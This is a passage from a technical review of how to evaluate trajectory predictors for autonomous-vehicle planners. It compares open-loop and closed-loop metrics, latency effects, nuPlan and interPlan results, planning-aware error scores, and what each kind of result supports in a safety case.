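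An evaluator has to run the drives to measure dynamic error, so using it in place of a driving test saves little work. It is more useful for diagnosis, since it can show whether a poor drive coincided with poor forecasts. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that some gap remains between simulated and real people.

### The cost of a slow predictor

In the experiments above, the simulator waited for the predictor to finish. Tran and colleagues then limited the time available to DESPOT. At 30 Hz, the simulation ran in real time and the planner had about 33 milliseconds for each step. It had ten times as long at 3 Hz and thirty times as long at 1 Hz. The table gives the driving scores for five of the eight predictors.

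| | Time per prediction | 30 Hz | 3 Hz | 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant velocity** | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| **Constant acceleration** | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| **LSTM** | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| **HiVT** | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| **Nearest neighbour** | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

DESPOT needs many predictions to compare possible futures. In 33 milliseconds, it has time for at most 33 constant-velocity predictions but only one from HiVT, a neural network that accounts for the map and other road users. HiVT scored 0.137 below constant velocity in real time but 0.008 below it at 1 Hz, so most of its disadvantage came from its computing time. RVO makes one prediction per step, so these limits did not affect it in the experiment.

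LSTM, a simpler network, overtook constant velocity at 1 Hz, but by only 0.005. Constant velocity itself fell by 0.010 between 3 Hz and 1 Hz, although extra time should not make it worse, so differences of this size are probably noise.

Slow computation also makes the car act on an old view of the road. At 20 metres per second, it travels 10 metres during a half-second delay. *SWIFT* (2026) measured the effect of delay on a network that drives directly from camera images in the CARLA simulator. The network's driving score was 75.6 out of 100 at a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 at 500 milliseconds and 11.3 at 1,000 milliseconds. The longer delays also meant fewer decisions per second, which may have contributed to the lower scores. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), performance fell sharply at a much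 shorter delay. The networks completed at least 91 per cent of routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but collided on at least 83 per cent of routes with 200 milliseconds.

The tolerable delay evidently depends on the system and the task, so an evaluator should run the predictor on hardware like the car's and keep the simulation running while it computes.

### nuPlan, Val14 and interPlan

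Much of the later evidence comes from nuPlan, whose simulator turns its driving logs into 15-second scenarios. The other cars either replay their logged motion or follow the Intelligent Driver Model. A planner usually scores zero on a scenario if it causes a collision, leaves the road or makes almost no progress.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced *Val14*, a standard selection of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios covering 14 scenario types, and *PDM-Closed*, a planner with no learned parts. PDM-Closed combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to get 15 candidate trajectories. It assumes everyone else will keep a constant velocity, simulates each candidate and picks the one with the best score. It scores 92 out of 100 on Val14 when the other cars react, although it cannot change lanes.

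That result suggests that Val14 seldom requires a sophisticated forecast. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. It classed 20 as simulation failures, such as a car that starts off the road. In another eight, the simulated drivers did unrealistically dangerous things, such as running a red light. Thirteen were basic planner failures, such as getting stuck at a stop line. Only ten involved collisions with pedestrians or during merges, and none required negotiating a lane change with other drivers.

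They therefore built *interPlan* by modifying nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten of each type: roadworks, accident sites, jaywalkers, squeezing past a parked vehicle, overtaking one through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. In the lane changes, some simulated drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while others react only once it has fully merged. PDM-Closed scored 42 overall, the best result among the existing planners. (A larger version has 335 scenarios, according to *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025).)

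A harder benchmark is not necessarily a better test of prediction. PDM-Closed scored 62 on the interPlan lane changes without completing any, because it earned points for staying safe and comfortable in its original lane. An evaluator should therefore check both the overall score and how often the ego vehicle reached the goal lane.

### Predictors of different sizes with two planners

Bouzidi and colleagues used nuPlan to compare three neural predictors with smaller versions of themselves. MTR-Mini, for example, has 9.3 million parameters, 86 per cent fewer than MTR. They also tested simple kinematic forecasts and perfect predictions, which they took from the other road users' logged movements. They ran each one with both planners on the 50 interactive scenes described earlier. The table gives the number of scenes with a collision caused by the ego vehicle, followed by the average nuPlan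 score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | minADE (m) | Single-mode planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect predictions** | 0 | 6; 0.746 | 1; 0.881 |
| **Wayformer** | 0.50 | 7; 0.654 | 3; 0.837 |
| **Wayformer-Mini** | 0.53 | 5; 0.693 | 2; 0.836 |
| **MTR** | 0.60 | 6; 0.697 | 4; 0.818 |
| **MTR-Mini** | 0.64 | 8; 0.697 | 1; 0.850 |
| **Autobot** | 0.60 | 7; 0.585 | 4; 0.790 |
| **Autobot-Mini** | 1.20 | 7; 0.580 | 2; 0.805 |
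| **Kinematic forecasts** | 2.23 to 3.89 | 9; 0.697 | 2; 0.748 |

Wayformer was the most accurate predictor on held-out scenes like those in training, but it scored 0.837 with the contingency planner, while MTR-Mini scored 0.850. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that beyond some level, better accuracy does not necessarily improve driving, and that larger networks may be overfitting to the prediction benchmarks.

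The evidence is too weak to show that MTR-Mini is the better predictor. A collision sets a scene's score to zero, so one extra collision in a scene that would otherwise score 0.9 lowers the average over the 50 scenes by 0.018, which is more than the 0.013 gap between Wayformer and MTR-Mini. With the contingency planner, the largest difference in collision rates between predictors is 2 per cent against 8, or one collision against four. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.36, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. That test treats the two sets of scenes as independent, although they were the same 50. A paired test would give 0.25 at the lowest, and only if the other predictor also collided in the scene where MTR-Mini did.

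The choice of planner had a clearer effect. With every predictor, the contingency planner caused fewer collisions than the single-mode planner. Its lowest score, 0.748 with kinematic forecasts, was slightly higher than the single-mode planner's score with perfect predictions. The contingency planner also benefited from learned predictions, scoring at least 0.790 with all six neural predictors, while the single-mode planner did no better with any of them than with kinematic forecasts.

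The researchers also compared prediction error during each drive with the score lost relative to perfect predictions. The contingency planner's performance held up until the average error reached about 1.3 metres. Wayformer and MTR-Mini averaged errors of 0.87 and 0.98 metres during the drives, so both were plausibly accurate enough for this planner in most scenes.

All the other road users replayed their logged movements, so the dynamics gap, in Tran and colleagues' sense, was only partly present. The ego vehicle could drift into unfamiliar positions, but the other road users did not respond when it did. The experiment therefore cannot show whether any predictor correctly predicts the ego vehicle's influence on others.

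### Forecasts that keep changing

Open-loop benchmarks usually ask for one forecast per scene, whereas a car makes a new one every fraction of a second. If the forecast switches between the lane car yielding and going first, the planner may alternate between accelerating and braking. *Temporal consistency* is the stability of successive forecasts. Bouzidi and colleagues measure it by comparing two consecutive forecasts for the same future moment:

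TC = ‖x̂(made now) − x̂(made one step later)‖ / v

where x̂ is the predicted position at that moment, v is the road user's current speed, and lower values are more consistent. If a lane car travelling at 20 metres per second is first predicted to be 120 metres ahead and then 110 metres ahead, TC is 0.5.

The two Autobot versions had average values of 5.46 and 6.13, about twice those of the other neural predictors. They also had by far the lowest scores with the single-mode planner. Bouzidi and colleagues found that this planner had trouble settling on a plan when the most probable mode kept changing. The contingency planner, which plans for several modes, was less sensitive to these changes.

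Tran and colleagues found only a weak relationship between temporal consistency and driving performance with either of their planners, RVO and DESPOT. This is compatible with Bouzidi and colleagues' result if consistency matters mainly for certain planners. RVO keeps no plan from one step to the next, so it has nothing to revise, and DESPOT averages over many futures. Both also left the steering to another controller, whereas Bouzidi and colleagues' planners chose the whole trajectory.

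Bouzidi and colleagues' evidence also depends heavily on two related networks, the Autobots. These also had the worst negative log-likelihoods, so their poor probability estimates could have lowered the scores directly. Kinematic forecasts were the most consistent, with values just above 1, but with the single-mode planner they scored no better than MTR.

A numerical average may miss the changes that matter most. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) proposes checking whether the predicted interaction, such as who passes first, switches back and forth. A single change from "the lane car goes first" to "the ramp car goes first" counts as consistent, because a predictor should be able to correct itself, but changing back again does not. An evaluator could test the effect of inconsistency directly by randomly deciding whether to swap the probabilities of a predictor's two most likely modes, either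 once at the start of each scene or again at every step. If a swap is equally likely in both versions, the average accuracy at each step stays the same for a given set of scenes, and only the stability differs.

### Planners given perfect predictions

In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested planners that combine prediction and planning. They ran each planner with its own predictions, with perfect predictions and with none, and included PDM-Closed as a baseline. In reactive traffic, a perfect prediction has to depend on the ego vehicle's plan, so they used the Intelligent Driver Model to calculate how the simulated cars would respond. Pedestrians followed their recorded paths. The table gives the scores in reactive traffic, out of 100.

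| | Val14: own | Val14: perfect | Val14: none | interPlan: own | interPlan: perfect | interPlan: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DTPP** | 68.23 | 64.04 | 54.81 | 37.27 | 25.12 | 21.72 |
| **GameFormer** | 34.98 | 34.82 | 26.71 | 4.10 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| **GameFormer + DIPP** | 80.95 | 81.15 | 51.14 | 21.26 | 19.00 | 13.19 |
| **DIPP** | 77.65 | 79.02 | 56.86 | 21.25 | 12.90 | 13.07 |

Perfect predictions brought no substantial improvement. On Val14, they raised the scores of the two DIPP versions by at most 1.4 points and lowered the others. PDM-Closed gained 1.0 point in replayed traffic, where the recorded future is exactly what happens. On interPlan, all four planners in the table did worse. Because interPlan is small, one scenario can change a score by up to 1.25 points. GameFormer's loss of 0.82 therefore means little, but DIPP's loss of 8.35 must have come from at least seven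 scenarios.

DTPP shows why better predictions can make a planner worse. It builds a tree of candidate plans, predicts how others will respond to each, and ranks the plans with a cost function fitted by inverse reinforcement learning. Because the cost function's weights were learned alongside imperfect predictions, they may compensate for prediction errors. For example, if the predictor usually placed other cars too close, training could have produced a weak penalty for small gaps. With accurate predictions, that penalty would let the ego vehicle drive too close to other cars. Perfect predictions reduced DTPP's collisions on interPlan, however, so its lower overall score must have come from other parts of the metric, such as progress or completed lane changes.

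Removing the predictions lowered every closed-loop score compared with using the planner's own predictions, which suggests that the planners use forecasts. But the size of the drop depends on how the predictions are removed. The researchers set all the predicted coordinates to zero, which lowered PDM-Closed's score on Val14 from 92 to 40. The score fell only from 92 to 86 when Dauner and colleagues switched off the planner's forecasting. The zeros may have acted as false positions rather than missing information, so the larger drop probably overstates the value of forecasts.

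Distelzweig and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck is the set of candidate plans. In one interPlan scene that required several lane changes, none of the learned planners they illustrated proposed a lane change. A forecast cannot help a planner choose a manoeuvre that is not among its candidates. The researchers extended PDM-Closed with candidates that move into other lanes, creating the SPDM planner used as a baseline for BIBeR. With 60 candidates each, SPDM scored 63.7 on interPlan and PDM-Closed scored 43.0. On Val14, where lane changes are seldom necessary, the two scored almost the same.

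### Are weak planners or easy scenes to blame?

One could argue that these experiments are a poor test of displacement error. If the planner cannot use a good forecast, or the scene doesn't require one, prediction accuracy will not correlate with driving performance, however well the evaluator measures it. The three studies differ enough to test parts of this argument.

| | Tran and colleagues | Bouzidi and colleagues | Distelzweig and colleagues |
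|---|---|---|---|
| **Main comparison** | Eight predictors | Eight sources of predictions | Own, perfect and no predictions |
| **Scenes** | 50 random routes per predictor | 50 selected for interaction | 1,118 ordinary and 80 difficult |
| **Other road users** | Reactive | Log replay | Both, depending on the test |
| **Effect of perfect predictions** | Not tested | Best score with both planners | Small gains or losses |

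The argument about planners is well supported. Bouzidi and colleagues found that neural predictors improved on kinematic forecasts only with the more capable planner, and SPDM gained about 20 points from better candidates while using simple forecasts. But a sophisticated planner does not guarantee that prediction accuracy on a dataset will correlate with driving performance. Of the two planners Tran and colleagues tested, the more advanced one, DESPOT, had the less favourable correlation.

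Easy scenes probably explain why perfect predictions made so little difference on Val14, but they do not explain the losses on interPlan. Difficult scenes may also require manoeuvres that the planner cannot produce. The simulated drivers affect the comparison too. When Peng and colleagues replaced rule-based cars with learned ones on difficult nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75 to 67, while that of PlanTF, a planner trained by imitation, rose from 60 to 73.

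Five of the six neural predictors in Bouzidi and colleagues' study had a minADE between 0.50 and 0.64 metres. With only 50 scenes, random variation could easily hide the effect of such small differences. The larger gap in accuracy between neural and kinematic predictors did show up in the contingency planner's scores. These results are consistent with large improvements in accuracy helping a capable planner and small ones making little difference.

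Small improvements in a forecast are also likely to leave most decisions unchanged, because most changes in a forecast affect plans that the planner would have rejected anyway. In Wang's experiment with separated forecasts, the planner version more sensitive to the pairing changed the relative costs of its candidate plans in 87.9 per cent of cases, but changed its choice in only 8.1 per cent.

More scenes would help, but the evaluator also has to compare predictors, not just scenes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) tested predictors on 9,059 scenarios and found that larger average displacement errors (ADE) went with better driving, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.42. They calculated each correlation for a single predictor, so it compares easy and hard scenes rather than accurate and inaccurate predictors. Larger errors also went with more efficient driving,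 probably because positions are harder to predict in fast-moving traffic, where the ego vehicle also makes good progress. The result shows that ADE is a poor guide to which scenes will go badly, but not that a less accurate predictor would improve the driving in any of them.

Even if weak planners explain much of the missing correlation, anyone choosing a predictor for a particular car still has to test it with that car's planner. The explanation is more useful for deciding what to improve.

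### Finding out whether the predictor or the planner is at fault

Evaluators can estimate how much a better predictor could help a planner by replacing the learned predictions with perfect ones. They run the same planner in the same scenes with each set of predictions and compare the results scene by scene.

| | Good drive with perfect predictions | Bad drive with perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|
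| **Good drive with learned predictions** | No fault visible | The planner benefits from prediction errors |
| **Bad drive with learned predictions** | Prediction errors are the likely cause | The planner, the scene or the simulator is at fault |

Bouzidi and colleagues' single-mode planner collided in six scenes (12 per cent) when given perfect predictions. The other road users were log replays, so these predictions matched their movements exactly, and prediction errors cannot explain the collisions. With Wayformer-Mini's predictions, the planner collided in five scenes. At least one scene therefore belongs in the top right of the table, where a wrong prediction happened to prevent a collision.

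The average scores give a rough idea of how much room is left for improvement. With the contingency planner, replacing MTR-Mini's forecasts with perfect ones raised the score from 0.850 to 0.881. The remaining gap of 0.119 to a perfect score must come from the planner, the scenes or the scoring. A score of 1 may not be achievable, since even the recorded human trajectories score 94 out of 100 on Val14 in replayed traffic.

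The same method works outside driving. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) applied it to simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. In a task with two rooms joined by a doorway, a planner with a suitable cost function solved every case when given perfect predictions, so prediction errors had caused all its failures with learned predictions. With a cost function based on straight-line distance, perfect predictions lowered the success rate by 5 to 8 percentage points. In two other tasks, the planner with the suitable cost function still failed often with perfect predictions, which suggests that those failures had another cause.

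For a car in reactive traffic, the substitution can require a lot of computation, because the simulator's response has to be calculated for each candidate plan. The study of navigation and manipulation used 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds of planning, and the computation required limited its test of perfect predictions to part of the benchmark.

No predictor can also foresee every response when drivers behave partly at random. Take the earlier merge that earns 10 if the lane driver yields and loses 40 if not, with a 78 per cent chance of yielding. A planner given each driver's actual response in advance merges only when the driver yields, and earns 7.8 on average. A planner given only the correct probability should always wait, and earns 0. No forecast made from the available information could recover the difference of 7.8, so it doesn't reflect an error in the predictor. If the evaluator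 controls how the simulated drivers choose, it is fairer to give the planner the true probability of each response instead.

Perfect predictions may also come in a form the planner was not built for. A contingency planner that receives one certain future has no alternatives to prepare for. A planner with a learned cost function may need its weights refitted, because weights tuned to one predictor's mistakes can be wrong for accurate forecasts. Running DTPP with perfect predictions before and after refitting would show how much of its performance loss came from this mismatch.

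Finally, the evaluator can add controlled amounts of error to the perfect predictions and see when the driving gets worse. The evaluator might shift every position by half a metre, reverse the predicted merging order in one scene out of ten, or make the forecast switch back and forth between two orders, and a planner may tolerate one of these errors much better than another. Because nothing else changes, any drop in the driving score is caused by the added error. Comparing two separately trained predictors cannot isolate the effect of an error in this way.

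## Weighting prediction errors by their effect on the plan

Adding errors one at a time shows which ones a planner tolerates, but each trial needs another closed-loop run, and the result depends on the simulator. Several groups have instead changed the open-loop score to give more weight to errors likely to alter the ego vehicle's plan. Wang and colleagues point out in their motion-prediction survey that most benchmarks still don't account for how a planner uses the predictions.

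Suppose the ego vehicle is overtaking a car in the next lane, and its planner slows down whenever the predicted gap between them is less than 1 metre. In the recording, the other car stays 1.5 metres away. One predictor places it a metre closer and another a metre further away, so both have an ADE of 1 metre. The first error makes the ego vehicle slow down unnecessarily, while the second doesn't change its plan.

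Which direction of prediction error is harmful depends on the scene. If the other car had drifted to within half a metre, predicting it a metre too far away would hide the danger, while predicting it too close would still lead to the right decision.

### Weighting by the sensitivity of a cost

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, weight each road user's prediction error by how strongly the prediction affects the cost of the ego vehicle's plan. (A cost is a utility with the sign reversed.) Their method has four steps:

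1. Learn a cost function c from human driving. It is a weighted sum of six features: distance from the lane centre, deviation from the lane's direction, distance to the goal, control effort, closeness to other road users now, and closeness to their predicted positions. The learning method, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, assumes only that small changes to the human's trajectory would not improve it.
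2. Put the predictor's output into the cost function and calculate how fast the cost changes as each predicted position moves slightly. The size of this gradient is the sensitivity gₐ for road user a.
3. Turn the sensitivities into weights. One option is f(a) = 1 + gₐ / Σg, where the sum runs over all road users in the scene.
4. Multiply each road user's error by its weight and average over the A road users.

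With ADE as the error, the result is

planning-informed ADE = (1/A) Σₐ f(a) × ADEₐ

In this invented example, two predictors have the same average error, and both give the same sensitivities.

| | Share of sensitivity | Weight | Predictor A's error | Predictor B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Merging car** | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.0 m | 0.2 m |
| **Car behind** | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.2 m | 1.0 m |
| **Pedestrian on the pavement** | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
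| **Plain average** | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Weighted average** | | | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Predictor B now scores better because it is more accurate about the merging car. The correction is mild because these weights range only from 1 to 2. A 3-metre error for the pedestrian would still count for more than a 1-metre error for the merging car.

### Results in simulation and on real data

Ivanovic and Pavone first tried the method in a simple simulation, in which an ego vehicle has to reach a goal while another vehicle approaches head-on. Two predictions had the same ADE, but one had the other vehicle veering into the ego vehicle's path and the other had it steering away. The sensitivities were 0.90 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the vehicle's true future. Here the researchers used a different weight,

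f = 1 + max(0, g_predicted − g_true)

which gives 1.33 for the first prediction and 1 for the second. The first prediction's weighted error is therefore a third higher. (The paper says 25 per cent, which is how much lower the second one is.)

This weight increases the penalty for false alarms but not for missed dangers. A prediction that the other vehicle will steer away gets no extra weight, although an ego vehicle that planned with it might swerve too little. Replacing the formula's one-sided difference with an absolute difference would give weights of 1.33 and 1.36, so the two errors would count almost equally.

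The test on real data used a cost function learned from 128 scenes in nuScenes, a collection of driving logs from Boston and Singapore. The errors of the neural predictor Trajectron++ were then grouped by sensitivity. Its most probable predictions were most accurate for the vehicles that mattered most to the plan. For pedestrians, its errors were largest at moderate sensitivity. The method also picked out a merging vehicle and people crossing the road. Distance alone is a poor substitute for sensitivity, because the road users closest to the ego vehicle were often pedestrians on the pavement who had no effect on its plan.

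These results make the weights look sensible, but they do not show that the score is better at identifying good predictors. Ivanovic and Pavone tested only one predictor on real data and did not compare its score with closed-loop driving. The learned cost is also open to doubt, because the recordings probably contain little information about its term for predicted positions, which determines the weights. Trajectories that minimised the full cost stayed close to the human ones, with the largest deviation in each scene averaging about 0.6 metres in each direction, and leaving out that term increased this average by only 4 centimetres. As written, the term also depends only on the road user expected to come closest, so it gives extra weight to one road user at a time.

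### Comparing plans and decisions directly

An evaluator can also run a planner on the true inputs and on a model's estimates of them, then compare the results. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) did this for object detectors in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. Their score, PKL, measures how much a neural planner's distribution of future positions changes when detected objects replace the true ones. When PKL and a standard detection score ranked the danger of errors differently, human raters agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time.

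*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar comparison to train predictors. Its objective, CAPO, gives a pedestrian more weight if replacing the recorded trajectory with a predicted one changes the planner's controls. The best version led to one collision in 100 simulated drives, compared with 11 for unweighted training and four for gradient weights. Its average displacement error (ADE) was slightly worse than with unweighted training.

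A changed plan is not always a worse one, since the planner may switch between two equally good options. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, therefore use regret. After a drive, they take what the other road users did as fixed and calculate how good each of the ego vehicle's options would have been. Rewards are hard to compare across scenes, so they convert them into probabilities:

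regret = max P(a) − P(action taken), with P(a) ∝ exp(reward of a)

In one scene, the ego vehicle changed lanes and crashed because it predicted that a stopped truck would move. In another, it swerved hard to avoid traffic. The lost reward was almost the same in both scenes (11.4 and 11.7), but the converted regrets, 0.56 and 0.34, better reflect how serious the two mistakes were.

Across 96 simulated drives, the 20 scenes with the highest ADE overlapped by only 35 per cent with the 20 with the highest regret. Retraining on 20 high-regret scenes reduced collision cost in other high-regret scenes by 65 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for retraining on 20 random scenes, but the test included only three high-regret scenes. This kind of regret is useful for finding the failures of a predictor already in use, but less suited to screening new predictors, because each would first have to be used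 in a drive.

### Adapting the score to the scene

Da and colleagues, who found that larger prediction errors went with better driving, proposed a score called ED-Eva that does not require comparing plans. They argue that a planner needs accurate predictions on a quiet highway, but at a busy junction it needs to know everything the other drivers might plausibly do. ED-Eva therefore gives less weight to the accuracy of predictions and more to their diversity as a scene becomes more critical.

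A small neural network first estimates the probability P_c that the scene is critical. It receives the positions, speeds and accelerations of the ego vehicle and its nearest neighbours over 15 time steps, and links vehicles that start within 5 metres of each other. The researchers trained it in a simulator, using collisions to identify critical scenes. In one sequence, P_c was 0.12 while the traffic moved steadily and 0.91 when a car sped up and cut back towards the others. On new scenes, 89 per cent of those the network flagged were critical. This figure, its precision, does not measure how many critical scenes it missed.

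To measure diversity, they fit a mixture of normal distributions to the predicted positions at each time step and summarise it by a single covariance matrix Σ. The diversity score is

GAD = average of √(det Σ)

over time steps and predictions. If the positions have a standard deviation of 3 metres along the road and 1 metre across it, √(det Σ) is 3. The full score is

ED-Eva = P_c × GAD − (1 − P_c) × ADE

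Suppose predictor A has a GAD of 2 and an ADE of 1.5, and predictor B has a GAD of 0.5 and an ADE of 0.8. At P_c = 0.9, A scores 1.65 and B scores 0.37. At P_c = 0.1, A scores −1.15 and B scores −0.67, so the ranking reverses.

A higher GAD does not always mean more of the diversity that a planner needs. In a highway merge, the lane driver stays in the lane whether yielding or going first. Two equally likely modes 10.5 metres apart, with a sideways spread of 0.1 metres, have a √(det Σ) of about 0.5. A single mode with a spread of 1 metre in both directions has a √(det Σ) of 1, although it includes only one merging order. GAD also increases with spread in directions where nobody would drive.

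Da and colleagues tested ED-Eva in the same closed-loop drives as ADE, with one planner and three neural predictors. The table shows how each score correlates with overall driving performance, which combines safety, comfort and efficiency. They reversed the sign of the error scores, so a useful score should have a positive correlation in every column.

| | MTR | Autobot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
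| **ADE, sign reversed** | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| **minADE, sign reversed** | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| **GAD alone** | −0.59 | 0.61 | −0.59 |
| **ED-Eva** | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

ED-Eva is the only score whose correlation with driving performance has the right sign for all three predictors, but the correlation is weak and accounts for 3 to 7 per cent of the variation. Its correlation with the collision measure also has the right sign but is weaker, between −0.11 and −0.16.

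Like Da and colleagues' ADE results, these correlations compare scenes rather than predictors, so they do not show whether ED-Eva would pick the best predictor, which is its purpose. Any predictor's score also rises with P_c, so ED-Eva could correlate with driving performance simply because the planner did better in scenes that the network classed as critical. Correlating P_c alone with driving performance would test this. ED-Eva also did not remove the need for simulation in these tests, because Da and colleagues calculated it during the closed-loop drives.

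### Objections and replies

A planning-aware score depends on the planner used to compute it. Ivanovic and Pavone note that a bad PKL score may reflect a weak planner rather than a weak detector. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) adds that PKL's planner has no route to follow, so it may have no basis for choosing a turn at a junction. A cost function learned from human drivers avoids dependence on a specific planner, but the car under test may weigh risks differently from those drivers. Dependence on the planner is useful when choosing a predictor for a particular car, because Bouzidi and colleagues found that a predictor's compatibility with the planner affects how well the car drives. In that case, the evaluation should use the car's own planner. A public benchmark could report scores for several planners.

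The planner may also ignore real dangers. If it does not respond to cyclists coming up from behind, errors in predicting them will not change the plan, so the score will not include those errors. Giving every error a weight of at least 1, as Ivanovic and Pavone do, partly solves this because the errors still count. An evaluator can also remove road users from a scene one at a time, as Philion and colleagues did, and check that the plan changes when a dangerous one is removed.

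Gradient-based weights can miss dangers that the planner responds to. Ivanovic and Pavone's collision penalty is a bell curve, which is flat at its peak. If the curve's width is 2 metres, its slope is 0.30 when the predicted gap between the two vehicles is 2 metres, but zero when they are predicted to be in the same place. A predicted direct hit can therefore get less weight than a near miss. McAllister and colleagues warn that a local gradient may be a poor measure of relevance. Replacing the whole trajectory and running the planner again avoids this problem.

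There is also evidence that planning-aware scores can do worse than simpler ones. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 object detectors in the same driving system in the CARLA simulator. The table shows how strongly each offline score correlated with the results of the drives.

| | Driving score | Number of collisions |
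|---|---|---|
| **nuScenes Detection Score** | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| **Average precision** | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| **Average distance between plans** | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| **Final distance between plans** | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The last two rows compare plans made from detected and true objects, using the same planner that drove the car. The differences in the first column could be due to chance, because with 16 detectors the 95 per cent interval around 0.78 runs from about 0.47 to 0.92. The gap for collisions is larger. Schreier and colleagues tested detectors, not predictors, and did not test PKL itself. Distance between plans may also be a poor measure, because it treats unnecessary braking the same as failing to brake. Still, an evaluator should not assume that involving a planner improves a score.

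Finally, road users in the recorded scene do not react to the plan. Philion and colleagues argue that this is reasonable over a short horizon, but it can distort the score. *iPad* (2025), a paper on an end-to-end driving system, compared 20 versions of the system saved at different points in training. Versions with better offline collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop, possibly because the offline test assumed that other road users would not react.

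Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, offer a partial remedy for tests of planners. They score a four-second plan in traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model, then score new plans from prepared scenes with different starting positions, giving more weight to scenes that start close to where the first plan ended. Across 83 planners, the resulting scores correlated at 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test. An evaluator could apply this method to predictors by keeping the planner fixed, although the other drivers' responses would still come from a formula.

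### Choosing and validating a score

Planning-aware scores are most useful for narrowing down a long list of candidates. In Schreier and colleagues' experiment, scoring a detector offline took about four minutes, while the driving test took three days on one graphics processor. At those rates, scoring 40 candidates offline and driving with only the best eight would take about 24 days, compared with 120 days for driving with all 40. Including a few low-ranked candidates in the driving test would help show whether selecting by offline score discards good ones.

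Before relying on a score with a new planner, the evaluator should run the planner with a varied set of predictors, including some with deliberately added errors, in the same scenes and with the same reactive traffic. The evaluator then calculates the offline scores on separate recordings and checks how often the predictor with the better score also leads to better driving. The new score should beat ADE, minADE and negative log-likelihood on this test. Each drive should also be repeated, because Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of driving benchmarks, put the variation between runs of the same model at about 5 points out of 100.

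In their validation, the collision-and-progress score ranked 25 of 28 pairs of driving systems correctly. A simpler formula, which multiplied only the scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress, did equally well, as did several other combinations. Eight systems were too few to tell the formulas apart. The evaluator should therefore choose the formula on one group of predictors and test it on another.

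The validation set should also resemble the candidates that the score will rank. Better offline collision scores correlated with better driving across Wang and colleagues' eight systems (correlation 0.45), but the relationship was negative across *iPad*'s saved versions of one system. A score that works for comparing different designs may therefore mislead an engineer choosing between versions of the same network. The score should also be validated again when the planner changes, because the new planner may respond to different errors.

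## What each kind of result supports as a safety claim

An engineer shortlisting predictors can tolerate a score that sometimes picks the wrong one, because a driving test comes next. Letting the car merge on a public highway requires a stronger argument, which developers and regulators usually present as a *safety case*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of draft UN rules by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market.

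### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "the ego vehicle merges on this city's highways without unreasonable risk". The evidence consists of test results, analyses and driving records. In the argument, developers explain why the evidence supports the claim and state their assumptions. No single test covers a claim this broad, so they split it into narrower ones. For the merge, they might claim that the predictor accurately estimates the probability that the lane driver will yield, and that the planner chooses well when this estimate is accurate.

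In the merge example, merging scores 10 if the lane driver yields and −40 if not, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of yielding is above 0.8. If the evaluator can show that the predicted chance is always within 0.02 of the true one, the planner can choose wrongly only when the true chance is within 0.02 of that threshold. A wrong choice then lowers the expected score by at most 50 × 0.02 = 1.

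This argument derives a claim about decisions from a claim about predictions. It assumes that the true chance describes how people respond when the ego vehicle merges, that the limit of 0.02 holds in every scene, and that 10 and −40 are the right rewards. A minADE of half a metre can't replace the limit of 0.02, because minADE doesn't measure the error in the predicted chance.

### The strongest claim for each result

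| Result | Strongest claim it supports | Assumptions | Tempting claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-loop score** | The predictor is this accurate in traffic like the test scenes | The scenes are representative, and the inputs are as noisy as the car's own | A car that uses the predictor drives safely |
| **Planner-weighted score** | The predictor's errors have little effect on this planner's choices in recorded scenes | The score reflects the car's real planner, which responds to real dangers | The remaining errors are harmless |
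| **Parameter recovery** | The method recovers the utilities of simulated drivers from this much data | Real drivers choose in the way the method assumes, and the real logs are as varied | The weights learned from real logs are what real drivers care about |
| **Decision test** | Relying on the model costs this planner at most this much reward with these simulated drivers | People respond as the simulated drivers do, and the reward covers what matters | The model leads to good decisions among real drivers |
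| **Closed-loop simulation** | The whole system's collision rate in scenes of this kind is below a stated limit | The scenes are independent samples, and the simulated traffic, sensors and delays are realistic | The car will have the same collision rate per mile on the road |
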